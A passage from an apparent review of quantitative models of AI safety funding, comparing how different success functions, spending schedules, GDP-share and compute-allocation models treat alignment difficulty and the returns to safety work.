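Shulman's deeper objection, made in response to Dickens, was that if a model's prior fixes the distribution of effectiveness in advance, evidence can't change it. Geologists have good evidence that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so many actions might have very large long-run effects. But under the log-normal prior, an intervention 10 billion times as good as GiveDirectly is 20 standard deviations from the median, with a probability of less than 1 in 10⁸⁸, which no realistic evidence could overcome. Shulman suggested combining several possible priors and letting evidence change their weights. Dickens expected that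 a mixture of 90% log-normal and 10% Pareto would make very high estimates much more credible.

Another commenter doubted that the prior was useful at all, arguing that it only predicts whether a person will find a calculation convincing, which they could discover by looking at the calculation. The commenter added that the prior makes the spreadsheet more complicated, and so more likely to contain errors. Dickens's reply to a different critic partly answers this. He thought most people relied far too much on intuition and should use explicit models alongside it.

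### Why the same uncertainty can raise or lower the value

Suppose one person is sure that alignment will take a million hours of work, and another thinks it is equally likely to take 100,000 hours or 10 million. Both estimates have the same centre on a logarithmic scale. If each hour completes a proportional share of the solution, the first person expects an hour to complete one millionth of it. The second expects either ten millionths or a tenth of a millionth, which averages about five millionths. In a simple expected-value calculation, the uncertainty makes an hour about five times as valuable, because the easy case raises the average more than the hard case lowers it.

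In a threshold model like Cotton-Barratt's, uncertainty about the total work required can raise or lower the value of an additional hour. If the field will probably do far less work than the central estimate, a wider range makes the next hour more valuable because it raises the chance that the requirement is within reach. If the field will end up close to the central estimate, a wider range makes the next hour less valuable because it lowers the probability that the requirement is close to the amount of work the field will do.

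Dickens's method also penalizes uncertainty. It starts with the same calculation, but the gap between 100,000 and 10 million hours widens the estimate, and a wider estimate gets less weight. With estimates as large as his, the penalty outweighs the gain from the easy case.

Whether to discount the estimate depends on what the range describes. If it describes a person's belief about the required hours after considering everything they know, including how hard similar problems have been and how often such calculations go wrong, it already includes a prior. The plain average is then the right answer, and a further discount would repeat the double counting that Dickens caught in his own widths. But if the range comes from a rough calculation that its author would not have published had the result looked unimpressive, the high end probably reflects error more than real opportunity, and some discount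 is justified.

Published ranges for alignment probably mix the two kinds of uncertainty. They come from people who already find the subject important, which is a reason to discount them. But the required work is also uncertain in itself, since nobody has ever made a highly capable AI system safe. Dickens's model applies the same discount to both kinds of uncertainty. A user could separate them by averaging over the required work first and applying the prior only to the remaining error, although that error would be hard to estimate.

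### When safety and capability research race each other

*FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (Gooen and Shovelain, 2015) proposes a model in which success depends on two research thresholds, one for safety and one that sets the deadline. F is the amount of research still needed to build a friendly AI, and G is the amount still needed to build any artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the intellectual tasks a human can. The result is a friendly AI if researchers reach F first and an unfriendly one if they reach G first.

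Gooen and Shovelain measure both thresholds in loosely defined units of research, not in time or money. They treat these units as comparable, so difficulty in their model is the ratio F/G. They think F is larger.

Safety research can also help people build more capable AI, which Gooen and Shovelain call leakage. Suppose a project produces f units of safety research and g units of capability research. It improves the situation, by their standard, if it lowers the ratio of the work remaining:

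(F − f) / (G − g) < F / G

Multiplying out and cancelling F × G from both sides gives:

g / f < G / F

Suppose that F is the amount of safety research required and G is the amount of capability research required. A project improves the ratio G/F only if its leakage, meaning its capability research per unit of safety research, is less than G/F. In one example, F is 2,000 and G is 200, so leakage must be below 0.1. A mathematics paper with leakage of 0.09 meets this condition, but a simulation of a rat with leakage of 0.17 does not, even though it produces six times as much safety research as capability research. The limit is lower when safety is harder relative to capability. If F is 2,000 and G is only 20, even a paper with 20 units of safety research and one of capability research lowers G/F.

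Their second model adds time. A group of safety researchers wants to finish F before the rest of the world finishes G. If outsiders do very little safety research and everyone works at a constant rate, the group succeeds only if

group's safety research per year > (F/G) × (outsiders' capability research per year) / (1 − (F/G) × leakage)

With F/G at 10 and no leakage, the group has to produce ten times as much research as all the world's capability researchers. With a leakage of 0.05, that multiple rises to twenty. Gooen and Shovelain called these numbers "a bit depressing". The requirement rises faster than the difficulty. For example, at the same leakage, the multiple is sixty if F/G is 15, and no amount of research is enough if F/G is 20.

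Both thresholds are fixed in this model, and Gooen and Shovelain list uncertainty among the things they left out. Adding it changes the advice. If G is 200 and F is equally likely to be 500 or 3,500 (an average of 2,000), the maximum leakage is 0.4 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, so the rat simulation helps if safety is easier than expected and does harm if it is harder.

The ratio test also looks too strict when the total work required is unknown. Suppose outsiders produce one unit of safety research for every unit of capability research. When they finish the 200 units of capability research, they have done 200 of the 2,000 units of safety research required, a shortfall of 1,800. The rat simulation adds six units of safety research and one of capability research. The added capability research brings the deadline slightly closer, so outsiders do one less unit of safety research,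 but the shortfall still drops to 1,795. If F is definitely 2,000, the field fails either way. If F is unknown, the five extra units slightly raise the chance that the work is enough. For a single project, the useful test is whether it adds more safety research than outsiders would have done in the time it uses up. The ratio F/G is a better standard for the whole field, because the world reaches a friendly AI only if its total research meets that ratio.

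One commenter thought that safety research might have a different structure, in which researchers first find a method that would make any sufficiently capable AI safe. This could take less work than building AGI and leak very little. But a system that used this method might need more advanced capabilities than an unsafe one, in which case developers would have to keep the dangerous capabilities secret until they had built the safe system. Gooen replied that the first part would mean that F is small, but he doubted that anyone could keep such secrets for long. The commenter also pointed out that some advances depend on earlier ones, so adding researchers brings diminishing returns within any given year. The model avoids this question by measuring research output instead of effort.

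Gooen thought the most controversial assumption was that whichever threshold comes first determines the outcome. He said the model wouldn't be very useful if people had a long time to work with an AGI as it developed.

### What Dickens has written since

Dickens's priorities no longer match the 2016 ranking. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) puts existential risk and AI misalignment first, as he did the year before. He had published a report that September on AI safety policy and advocacy, whereas the 2016 model estimated the value of research.

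Dickens's reasons for preferring policy concern difficulty. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* he argues that nobody knows how to write safety regulations that would prevent extinction, so the best outcome is to build no superintelligent AI until someone does. He still supports ordinary regulation because it can move things in the right direction. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (2026), he puts the chance of human extinction on the present course at 25% or more. He compares AI development unfavourably with the Apollo programme and estimates that capabilities research gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment.

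At that ratio, if research were proportional to investment, safety would finish first only if it needed less than a hundredth of the work that AGI still needs. Investment is a poor measure of research, since money may go further in a small field, but even if each dollar bought ten times as much research in safety, the limit would be only a tenth. Under a moratorium, outsiders' capability research falls to zero, and so does the minimum rate at which the safety group has to work. The group could then take as long as it needed, provided that the moratorium lasted and the group's own leakage stayed below G/F.

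## How do models of optimal spending describe the returns to safety work over time?

A government choosing a national budget, or a foundation that supplies most of a field's money, spends enough to move the field along the success function. Models of optimal spending therefore need the whole curve, not only its current slope. They also have to account for timing, because a fund's savings can grow, but if it saves for too long, the AI will arrive before the money is spent.

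### A fund that can spend or save

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model a single funder who controls all the money effective altruists have committed to AI risk, which they put at $4 billion. Each year the funder divides its money between research, influencing the people developing AGI, and investment. The aim is to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, averaged over the years in which it might arrive.

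The model keeps track of three stocks:

- Money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%, less whatever the funder spends.
- Research includes knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems that the community controls. Doubling a year's spending produces 23% more of it, and about 3% of the stock becomes irrelevant each year.
- Influence responds even less to money, with 15% more for a doubling. Half of it fades every 2.8 years. It also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it, so a dollar in 2022 bought 60% as much as in 2015 and will eventually buy 2% as much.

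Because returns diminish within each year, spending $10 million a year for five years produces about three times as much research as waiting and spending all $50 million in one year.

Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness, and an S-curve turns preparedness into a probability of success:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (Z − Z₀)))

Z is the community's preparedness when AGI arrives, Z₀ is the level that gives a 50% chance, and l is the steepness of the curve. The same curve follows from assuming a fixed but unknown threshold, as Cotton-Barratt does, with a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on Z₀. This distribution is on a linear scale, whereas Cotton-Barratt uses a logarithmic one.

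Users set the difficulty of alignment with two inputs, the chance of success if AGI arrived this year and the steepness. These determine how much more preparedness the community needs. The last three columns below are calculated from the formula.

| Case | Chance of success if AGI arrived now | Steepness | Gain from one more unit now | Extra units needed for a 50% chance | Gain from one more unit at that point |
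|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 3.8 points | 5.5 | 5 points |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 0.9 points | 22 | 2.5 points |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 0.2 points | 64 | 1.25 points |

(Cook and Corlouer also give 0.15 as their best guess for the steepness in the medium case, which shortens the distance from 22 units to 15.)

The hard case requires about twelve times as much extra preparedness as the easy one. If only research counted and none of it went out of date, producing twelve times as much in the same number of years would take about 3,500 times the spending. In this model, the main difficulty in the hard case is too little time.

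### When a harder problem means spending more

Cook and Corlouer solve numerically for the best spending schedule in each case. The table gives the average share of the fund that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Some entries for hard cases are ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places.

| Difficulty | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
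|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year, so every entry supports spending faster. A harder problem calls for more spending if AGI is close, but less if it is further off.

The S-curve explains most of this. A fund facing an easy problem is already near the steep part of the curve, where early spending has high returns, while a fund facing a hard problem is on the flat part. With decades available, the hard-problem fund does better to let its money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part. With eight years, saving is almost useless, so it spends quickly and gets as far along the curve as it can. Cook and Corlouer found the same pattern when they changed the size of the fund. A rich funder should head straight for the steep part, and a poor one should save.

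The recommended spending rates differ most in the cases where the choice of rate has the least effect on the chance of success. If AGI is expected around 2030, the best schedule raises the chance of success, discounted for later years, by 38% in relative terms in the easy case, 39% in the medium case and 12% in the hard case, compared with spending a steady 4% a year. In the hard case with AGI around 2050, the gain is less than 2%, so a funder who is very pessimistic about alignment and expects AGI late would gain very little by following the best schedule.

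The results for funds of different sizes show what the whole model implies about money. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Starting fund | Discounted chance of success | Gain per extra $1 billion since the row above | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 4.4% | | |
| $400 million | 9.2% | 13 points | 1.4 points |
| $2 billion | 21.9% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
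| $4 billion | 31.7% | 4.9 points | 9.8 points |
| $6 billion | 38.6% | 3.5 points | 11.8 points |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | 0.8 points | 10.3 points |

An extra dollar is worth less at every step down the table, even though the success function is an S-curve, because the diminishing returns within each year outweigh the steepening part of the curve. From $2 billion upwards, each doubling of spending adds roughly 10 to 12 points, which is close to the doubling rule, although the model doesn't assume that rule.

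### How far to trust the schedule

The model has around 40 inputs. Cook estimated their values and says he thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. The $4 billion is roughly 15% of effective altruist wealth at the time, and more than half of that wealth was Sam Bankman-Fried's estimated $17 billion. His company, FTX, collapsed weeks after the model was published. In the table above, halving the fund lowers the chance of success from about 32% to 22%, which gives an idea of how the collapse affected the forecast.

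In November 2022 Cook added a Monte Carlo version that draws nearly all the inputs at random. The best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Both are well below the 12% for a problem of medium difficulty and AGI around 2040. This version lets the funder spend heavily once AGI is visibly close, and Cook expected the best rates to be higher without that option. In the main model, however, the same option raised early spending.

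Cook and Corlouer built a second model, in which a community either builds up its capacity or uses it on work that helps immediately but loses value over time. The model defines difficulty by the chance of success if the community uses half its capacity in a single year, which is 50% for an easy problem, 25% for a medium one and 10% for a hard one. The best plan uses 5–10% of capacity a year if AGI is expected around 2030, and no more than about 3% a year for now if it is expected later.

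They think the model's biggest omission is safety research funded by others. If others fund very little, leaving it out is harmless, and if they fund a great deal, the fund's spending schedule hardly matters. The model also assigns no value to money left over when AGI arrives. Leftover money does have value in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, where donors can choose a spending rate only once a decade.

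### Do short timelines give donors more influence?

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to estimate how much a funder loses by planning for the wrong date. He compared forecasts centred on 2027 and 2039 for a problem of medium difficulty. A funder who was almost certain of the later date, and then learned that the earlier one was right, could raise the chance of success by about 40% in relative terms by switching plans. A funder who made the opposite mistake could gain about 20%. The gains were smallest for an easy problem, probably because the funder does well under any plan. Moving a forecast by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference.

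These comparisons assume that a success is worth the same whenever AGI arrives, apart from a 2% yearly discount, and that returns to spending never change. Neither is obvious. Longer timelines give governments and companies more time to notice the problem, which would probably shrink a philanthropist's share of the total effort. They also give donors more time to build organisations that can use large sums. If AI development is gradual, funders might be able to hire AI systems as safety researchers, which would be much easier to scale than hiring people. A researcher who could start useful work now may therefore have the most influence if AGI is near, while a donor with billions may have more if it takes another decade.

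The value of success may also depend on when AGI arrives. Suppose a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30% more if AGI arrived in 2035 than in 2027, because institutions had time to prepare. Removing one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 case would then be worth as much as removing 1.3 points in the 2027 case. This effect belongs in V, the value at stake, rather than in the success function.

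### How much of national income?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, replaces the philanthropic fund with a whole society that can either consume its income or spend it on safety. There is one danger, which arrives after T years. In his notation, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. The risk that remains is:

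δ = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^Y

Y is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year of GDP would eliminate. Jones writes the last factor in an equivalent exponential form. The function is a saturating exponential, so each dollar removes slightly less risk than the one before, and no amount of spending brings the risk below (1 − φ) × δ₀.

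Both φ and ξ represent alignment difficulty. A low φ means that much of the problem can't be solved with money, and a low ξ means that progress is expensive. Cook and Corlouer can leave out φ because a fund that exists only to make AGI go well has no better use for its money. They tell users to set aside worlds where AGI will certainly go well or certainly go badly, since those worlds don't affect the best spending schedule. A society that could spend the money on something else can't set those worlds aside.

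In the baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk, half of which can be removed. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones also assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, that an average American life is worth $10 million, and that future generations have no weight. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The table shows how this percentage changes when one input changes.

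| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP | Risk that remains | Share of removable risk eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% | 67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 44% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| A year of GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
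| A year of GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |
| One future generation counts, equal in size to today's | 29.5% | 0.56% | 87% |

The two kinds of difficulty affect optimal spending differently. It rises steadily with the removable share of risk, but peaks at a middling value of ξ, which reflects how effectively money reduces that risk. If money is much less effective, spending isn't worthwhile, and if it is much more effective, a modest budget is enough.

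Optimal spending is zero when even the first dollar is not worth spending. Jones approximates this condition as ξ × T × W < 1, where W is what people would pay to eliminate the removable part of the risk, in years of income. In the baseline, W is about 0.6 and the product is 3. The product falls below 1 if either the removable share of the risk or the effectiveness of money is one-fifth of its baseline value, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

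#### Ten million simulations

Jones then drew the inputs uniformly at random 10 million times. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, zero in 33.1%, and positive but below 1% in fewer than 2%. Giving some weight to future people raised the average to 18.4%, and allowing risks of up to 10% raised it to 20.7%. Optimal spending was still zero in 15% and 12.8% of those runs, respectively.

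Equal weight on every value of ξ expresses a fairly confident belief about difficulty rather than ignorance. Even in the easiest run that the ranges allow, where one year of GDP eliminates 99% of the removable risk, halving that risk would take about 15% of a year's GDP, or $4.7 trillion for the United States. Most of the philanthropic estimates assume that a few billion dollars would make a real difference, but none of the 10 million runs includes that possibility. In the baseline, reducing risk by one basis point costs over $1 trillion on average during the first year of GDP spent. In Cook and Corlouer's model, adding $400 million to the fund reduces risk at less than $3 million per basis point. Some of this gap arises because Jones's model has only half a percentage point of risk to remove, while theirs has up to 90 points.

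Jones's optimal spending would be lower if reducing risk were cheap. If the first basis point of risk reduction cost $100 million, Zhang's figure, and the other baseline values stayed the same, the first dollar would return $3,400, because a basis point is worth $340 billion with 340 million Americans and $10 million per life. Returns would then diminish so quickly that the best total budget would be about $41 billion over the decade, or roughly 0.01% of GDP a year. Jones's model gives a large optimal share of GDP only when safety is expensive but still achievable.

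#### Does the baseline pay for itself?

Jones's main results are inconsistent with his own figures for the value of life. In the baseline, spending a year of GDP cuts the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year of GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which return more than the average, return only about 40 cents each. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost around $134,000 per person for a benefit of about $33,000.

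The cause appears to be that the equation measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life relative to one year's income. Jones's own rule of thumb avoids this mismatch. It spreads the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk over two decades of payments, which gives about 5% of GDP a year before accounting for how effective the spending is.

If the value of life is measured in ten-year units too, optimal spending in the baseline is zero until the risk exceeds about 2.4%. It is 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and reaches the published 15.8% only at a 10% risk. A rough calculation suggests that zero would be optimal in about four-fifths of the simulations instead of a third. The argument for heavy spending would still hold for many readers. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on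 the question. With his modest allowance for future generations, optimal spending in the corrected baseline is about 5% of GDP even at a 1% risk.

The published conclusion has been stable. Jones's January 2025 draft used the same formula and baseline, and the March 2025 version put more emphasis on multiplying what people would pay by how effective the spending is. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, repeats the average of about 8% and the recommendation of at least 1%, which is more than $310 billion a year.

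Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large number without a success function. They estimate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid the risk from AI, even if that risk is as low as the most optimistic experts believe. The estimate assumes that paying removes the risk completely, so it gives an upper limit on what safety is worth and does not show how much safety the next dollar buys.

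### Spending computing power instead of money

The newest models measure effort in compute, the chips and electricity that AI companies use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a company that, at full speed, gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. The period of danger lasts 18 months, from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything, and carries a 75% chance that humans lose control. Gan takes the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the results as a scenario, not a forecast.

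In the success function, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, and each fixed increase in that stock halves the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per month. The hazard also grows as the AI becomes more capable. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole period. Unlike Jones's formula, this one has no share of risk that research can never remove. Instead, risk reduction is limited by how fast a company can learn before it builds the dangerous system.

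*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives the learning rate used in the calibration:

Learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

Half of normal progress needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute given to safety. Raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 20% makes learning 1.5 times as fast, and giving safety all the compute makes it only about 2.7 times as fast.

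Gan finds that a company could cut a 75% risk at full speed to 51% by moving compute from customers to safety early on, giving up about two months' worth of customer services. The same policy cuts a 25% risk to 14%. In both cases the total hazard falls by about half. Safety work comes early in the best plans because the knowledge it produces reduces risk from then on.

These models represent alignment difficulty as the productivity of safety research, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats as unknown. In the paper, a regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard without delaying the final system by more than a year, in case a rival overtakes. Without protection, the final system's hazard is about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. If all compute goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, or 17.2 months in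 total. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12-month delay, so it cannot meet both limits if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed.

That figure is only a minimum because it leaves no compute for building anything. Gan also describes a workable plan in which the company first puts all its compute into safety, then repeats its original development path, which by then takes a smaller share of a larger stock of chips. This plan requires productivity no more than 21% above the minimum. At that level, an 8% risk of catastrophe remains and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

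### The first dollar and the last

An S-curve and a saturating exponential can share a halfway point but differ at nearly every other level of effort. In the table, both reach a 50% chance of success at 10 units of effort. The S-curve has a steepness of 0.4, and the exponential halves the remaining risk with every 10 units.

| Effort so far | Success, exponential | Gain from the next unit | Success, S-curve | Gain from the next unit |
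|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.9 points | 2% | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 29% | 4.9 points | 12% | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 50% | 3.5 points | 50% | 10 points |
| 15 | 65% | 2.5 points | 88% | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 75% | 1.7 points | 98% | 0.7 points |

On the exponential, the first dollar always has the highest return. If it isn't worth spending, no later dollar is, so Jones can identify the cases where optimal spending is zero by checking only the first dollar. This test fails on an S-curve. Suppose a unit of effort is worth funding if it adds at least 3 points. The first unit adds only 0.7, but a programme of 16 units adds 90, more than the 48 needed to justify it. A programme that stops at 5 units adds only 10 points, below the 15 needed, so it is worse than doing nothing.

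The curves also imply different spending decisions when the problem gets harder. The next table moves the halfway point while holding the price at 3 points per unit and keeping the S-curve's steepness the same.

| Effort needed for a 50% chance | Best total effort, exponential | Best total effort, S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 11 | 11 |
| 10 units | 12 | 16 |
| 20 units | 4 | 26 |
| 30 units | 0 | 0 |

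For a problem that needs 20 units, a planner who assumes an exponential curve spends a little and accepts most of the risk, while one who assumes an S-curve spends more than six times as much. Both spend nothing on a problem that needs 30. As difficulty rises, the best budget shrinks towards zero on the exponential curve. On the S-curve it grows until the programme stops being worthwhile, then drops straight to zero, so a small change in estimated difficulty near that point can move the best budget from very large to nothing.

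The probability of catastrophe can follow an S-curve even when safety work shrinks the hazard exponentially. If safety work repeatedly halves the hazard, as in Gan's model, a 90% risk falls to 68%, then to 44%, then to 25%, so the second halving removes more risk than the first. This happens whenever the risk starts above about 63%. Jones applies the exponential directly to the probability, which makes almost no difference at a 1% risk. At a 90% risk, his formula would have the first halving remove 45 percentage points instead of 22, so a pessimist who used it would overestimate how much early spending reduces the risk.

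## Do any of the models let required effort rise as AI becomes more capable?

In Gan's model, the hazard grows as a company's AI becomes more capable, so safety research has to achieve more just to hold the risk steady. In most of the other models covered so far, AI capability doesn't appear at all, and in the rest it only sets the deadline for the safety work.

### Where capability appears

No estimate that starts with a price or a single chance of success includes AI capability. Zhang's $100 million per basis point, NunoSempere's range of costs and the Oxford Prioritisation Project's 18% chance for MIRI's agenda all describe the field at one moment. Shulman and Thornley judge what their package would achieve in one decade. Cotton-Barratt treats the threshold D as fixed but unknown, and Dickens does the same with the total hours required, giving a range. In the comparison with resilient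 foods, returns depend only on money already spent, and in Jordan Taylor's career table they depend only on the number of researchers. The Center for AI Safety discounts research by the date it is done, regardless of what AI systems can do by then. Users of Rethink Priorities' 2023 tool can set a higher yearly risk for some future eras, but a project's chance of having an effect stays the same. The fund curves in its 2026 model fall only as the funds receive more money.

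Other models use AI capability to determine how much time is left for safety work. Dewey and Cotton-Barratt ask how many people will work on safety by the time developers build risky systems, and Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late AI uses two periods. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* ends the user's career when AGI arrives, so a student who graduates in 2029 has about 3.6 working years. In Gooen and Shovelain's model, capability research brings the deadline closer but does not change the safety requirement F. Jones suggests that AI may make incomes grow rapidly, but the risk in his formula depends only on what people spend before the danger arrives.

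Cook and Corlouer come closest to modeling a rising requirement. They use the same S-curve whenever AGI arrives, and they list keeping many parameters constant among the model's critical limitations. But 3% of their research stock goes out of date each year, for example because AI developers adopt new methods, and this has a similar effect. Research done today keeps 74% of its value after ten years, so the community would need 36% more of it now to be as prepared for AGI in ten years as for AGI today. The 3% rate stays the same however fast AI advances.

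### What growth economists assume

Economists who study long-run growth have models in which danger rises with technology, though they apply them to technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, imagine a planner who decides how much of a society's potential output to consume and how much to give up for safety. Giving up output can mean paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but risky way of making things. The hazard, here the chance of catastrophe per year, is:

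δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum people could consume. They consume a fraction x of that maximum, and the remaining 1 − x goes to safety. The constant δ̄ sets the scale.

The exponent α sets how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β sets how strongly sacrificing consumption lowers it. If α is 1 and x stays the same, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard. If β is 2, consuming 10% less cuts the hazard by 19%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner require β to be above 1, so that the first sacrifices reduce the hazard more than later ones, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's cost estimates in support.

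Safety effort can keep up with technology only if β is greater than α. Since consumption equals A × x, replacing x with consumption divided by A gives:

δ = δ̄ × A^(α−β) × consumption^β

If people hold their consumption constant and put all further growth into safety, the hazard falls when β is greater than α and rises when β is less than α. The table uses α = 1 and β = 2, as in the paper's simulation, and shows what is needed to keep the hazard at its starting level. Society's total output at the start is set to 1.

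| Level of technology | Share of output needed for safety | Safety spending | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 68% | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |

When β is greater than α, the required spending rises without limit, but people still get richer. With α = 1.5 and β = 1.25, holding the hazard steady through a tenfold rise in technology would cut consumption by 37%, and further progress would cut it more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if β is no greater than α, people can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero, which would itself destroy civilisation.

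The hazard has to keep shrinking for humanity to survive in the long run, because even a constant 0.1% a year gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within 700 years. Whether the planner chooses to keep shrinking it depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, a rich society eventually gives up so much consumption for safety that the hazard shrinks towards zero, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain eventually, even when β is greater than α.

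The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and puts today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. Under the best plan, society spends nothing on safety until about 2049, after which the hazard declines. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. The authors admit that having the hazard rise only while society spends nothing on safety may be unappealing, and they show that small changes to the formula avoid this.

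The formula also implies a price for safety, although the paper doesn't state one. In the simulation, giving up the first 1% of output today removes 2% of the year's 0.1% risk, or a fifth of a basis point. With world output at roughly $100 trillion, removing a full basis point at that rate costs about $5 trillion, which is 50,000 times Zhang's price. This isn't an estimate of what AI safety costs, because the hazard covers every man-made catastrophe and the authors chose the exponents partly to make their graph clear.

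### Objections to the growth model

In Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper, the hazard depends on total consumption and the production of safety goods. The paper warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish fast. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* called the hazard formula "a vast simplification" and advised undecided readers to move only a little towards the paper's conclusions. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose argument appears in the forum post *Summary*, objected that technology, rather than consumption, plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their 2024 model, which ties the hazard to technology, withstands his criticism.

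The paper's main conclusion is that speeding up all technology usually makes humanity safer, because people spend less time in each dangerous state and society becomes richer and more cautious sooner. In the simulation, a ten-year leap forward today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. This result depends on safety policy responding to technology. In the paper's counterexample, the hazard is technology multiplied by a danger index that falls as 1/(1 + t)², regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over time is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is eventually certain. AI would resemble the counterexample if companies sped up everything else but safety research did not speed up with it.

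AI might also be dangerous mainly while developers are introducing new systems. For that case, the 2024 paper adds the speed of technological progress to the formula, which makes the effect of acceleration on long-run risk ambiguous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Growth above that rate would add to the risk.

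Growiec and Prettner use a weaker link between consumption and hazard in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In one of their formulas, the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of hazard. Ten doublings add ten times that amount, whereas with α = 1 they would multiply the hazard by about 1,000. The choice of formula greatly affects how much safety effort a rich society needs, but there is little historical evidence for choosing one, since no existential catastrophe has happened.

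### A similar formula for AI companies

Gan's hazard has the same general structure, with safety knowledge in place of consumption sacrificed:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the company's best AI, h(F) is the monthly hazard of having a system that capable, and k(F) is the hazard of each further step in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge. To keep λ at a chosen level, S has to grow by 0.69 every time the part in square brackets doubles.

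In the calibration, with 5% of compute going to safety, knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, which halves the hazard in about eight months. With 20% of compute, halving takes about five and a half months. Safety therefore keeps up only if the unprotected hazard takes at least that long to double. The rate comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project about how much a period of caution could reduce risk. Gan interprets this judgement as a 12-month pause that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

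In this model, learning depends on the share of compute used for safety, not the amount. Compute doubles every six months, so it grows by a factor of about 2.5 in the eight months that a halving takes. Once compute has grown well beyond its starting level, a company that keeps its safety share constant therefore needs roughly 2.5 times as much cumulative safety compute for each doubling of the unprotected hazard.

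Gan also compares two sources of compute for safety research. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each one arrives but prolongs exposure to existing systems. On balance, taking it from capability research removes 25% more hazard for the same amount of safety compute. Models with a fixed requirement leave out much of this advantage, because in them a delay only adds time for research and a more capable system doesn't require more safety work.

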